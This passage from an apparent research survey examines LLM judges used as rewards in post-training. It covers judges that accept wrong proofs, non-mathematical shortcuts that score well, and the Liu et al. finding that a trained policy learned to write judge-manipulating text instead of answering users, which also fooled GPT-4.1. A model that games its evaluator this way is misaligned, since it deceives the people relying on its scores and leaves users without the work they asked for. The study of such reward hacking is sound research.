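Accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a mistake, while rejecting one with the right answer may not be, since its argument may have gaps. Of the solutions the trained judge accepted, 37 percent still had wrong answers. Putting the known answer in the prompt cut that to less than 1 percent. The judge could compare a solution with a given answer but could not reliably find the error without one.

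Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognize the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, accepting proofs at a more realistic rate. The second row of the table supports this, since the untrained model with the strict prompt did about as well on proofs as the trained one and showed the same pattern on final answers. Training seems to have had much the same effect as telling the model to be strict. However, a missing justification is a real fault in a proof, so part of what the judge learned is legitimate grading.

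The training data also contained shortcuts that a judge could learn instead of checking proofs. On test proofs from the same source as the training set, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that used no mathematics. The rule rejected every proof about a problem that mentioned a triangle, accepted any other proof that contained a line of three hyphens, and rejected the rest. It was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, used hyphens to separate sections. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text was right 75.3 percent of the time.

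A team could run the balanced final-answer test on a judge trained on checkable pairs. The test should use problems the judge often fails to solve, because the judge could pass on easier ones by solving them itself.

### Training a policy against the judge

The hardest test of a judge is using it to reward a policy, because the policy is likely to learn to exploit any cue the judge relies on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test under controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, most of which have no answer to check.

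GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on those scores, so they learned its preferences rather than correctness. Some learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through GRPO. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge scored the trained policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

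Policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by the reference judge's scores too, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

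This apparent success for reasoning judges is misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of one policy and found that it had learned to write text that manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. This also worked on the reference judge, even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern, and on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time on creative writing.

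The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and apparently picked up its blind spots too. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited them much as they had exploited the judges that didn't reason, and the scores the policies received from the reference judge collapsed again. These judges are the closest to ones trained with the verdict reward, although their reward was more forgiving and still gave 0.89 out of 1 to a score three points away from the label.

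Accuracy on a fixed test set did little to predict these outcomes. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored 85.9 for agreement with the reference judge with the imitation stage and 85.1 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect, yet their training outcomes were very different. A good score on a benchmark such as PPE may likewise be a poor predictor of how well a judge will work as a reward.

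This experiment works better with math and code, because an answer key or a set of tests can replace the reference judge, and persuasive writing doesn't affect either. Zhu and colleagues did this for code. They trained two base models on the DeepCoder problems with different rewards and ran the resulting programs on four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
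|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork, general-purpose | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCoder reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Unit tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The policies trained with CodeScaler did better than those trained with the tests. If CodeScaler had relied mostly on cues that a policy can produce without writing a working program, its scores should have risen while the share of working programs stalled. In a longer run on 44,000 problems, CodeScaler stayed stable, but something similar to that failure happened with the general-purpose model. Responses grew rapidly in length and training collapsed.

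CodeScaler had some advantages in this test. It had trained on programs for the same problems, written by the smaller of the two policies. Zhu and colleagues also gave a reward of zero to any response whose code would not parse, which blocks one way of cheating. But adding that safeguard and a rescaled reward to the general-purpose model raised its policy's LiveCodeBench score only from 18.5 to 20.7 percent, while CodeScaler's policy reached 24.8. On two other sets of training problems, training with CodeScaler again gave better average results than training with tests, but language models wrote those tests, which were probably weaker. The results suggest that CodeScaler tracks whether programs work, including programs by a larger policy than the one it learned from, but they don't show how it does this without writing any reasoning.

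For judges that reason in text, the closest comparable result comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the judge about matched the answer key on MATH500, but that run lasted only 100 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policies trained against reasoning judges for at least 700 steps before the manipulation increased sharply.
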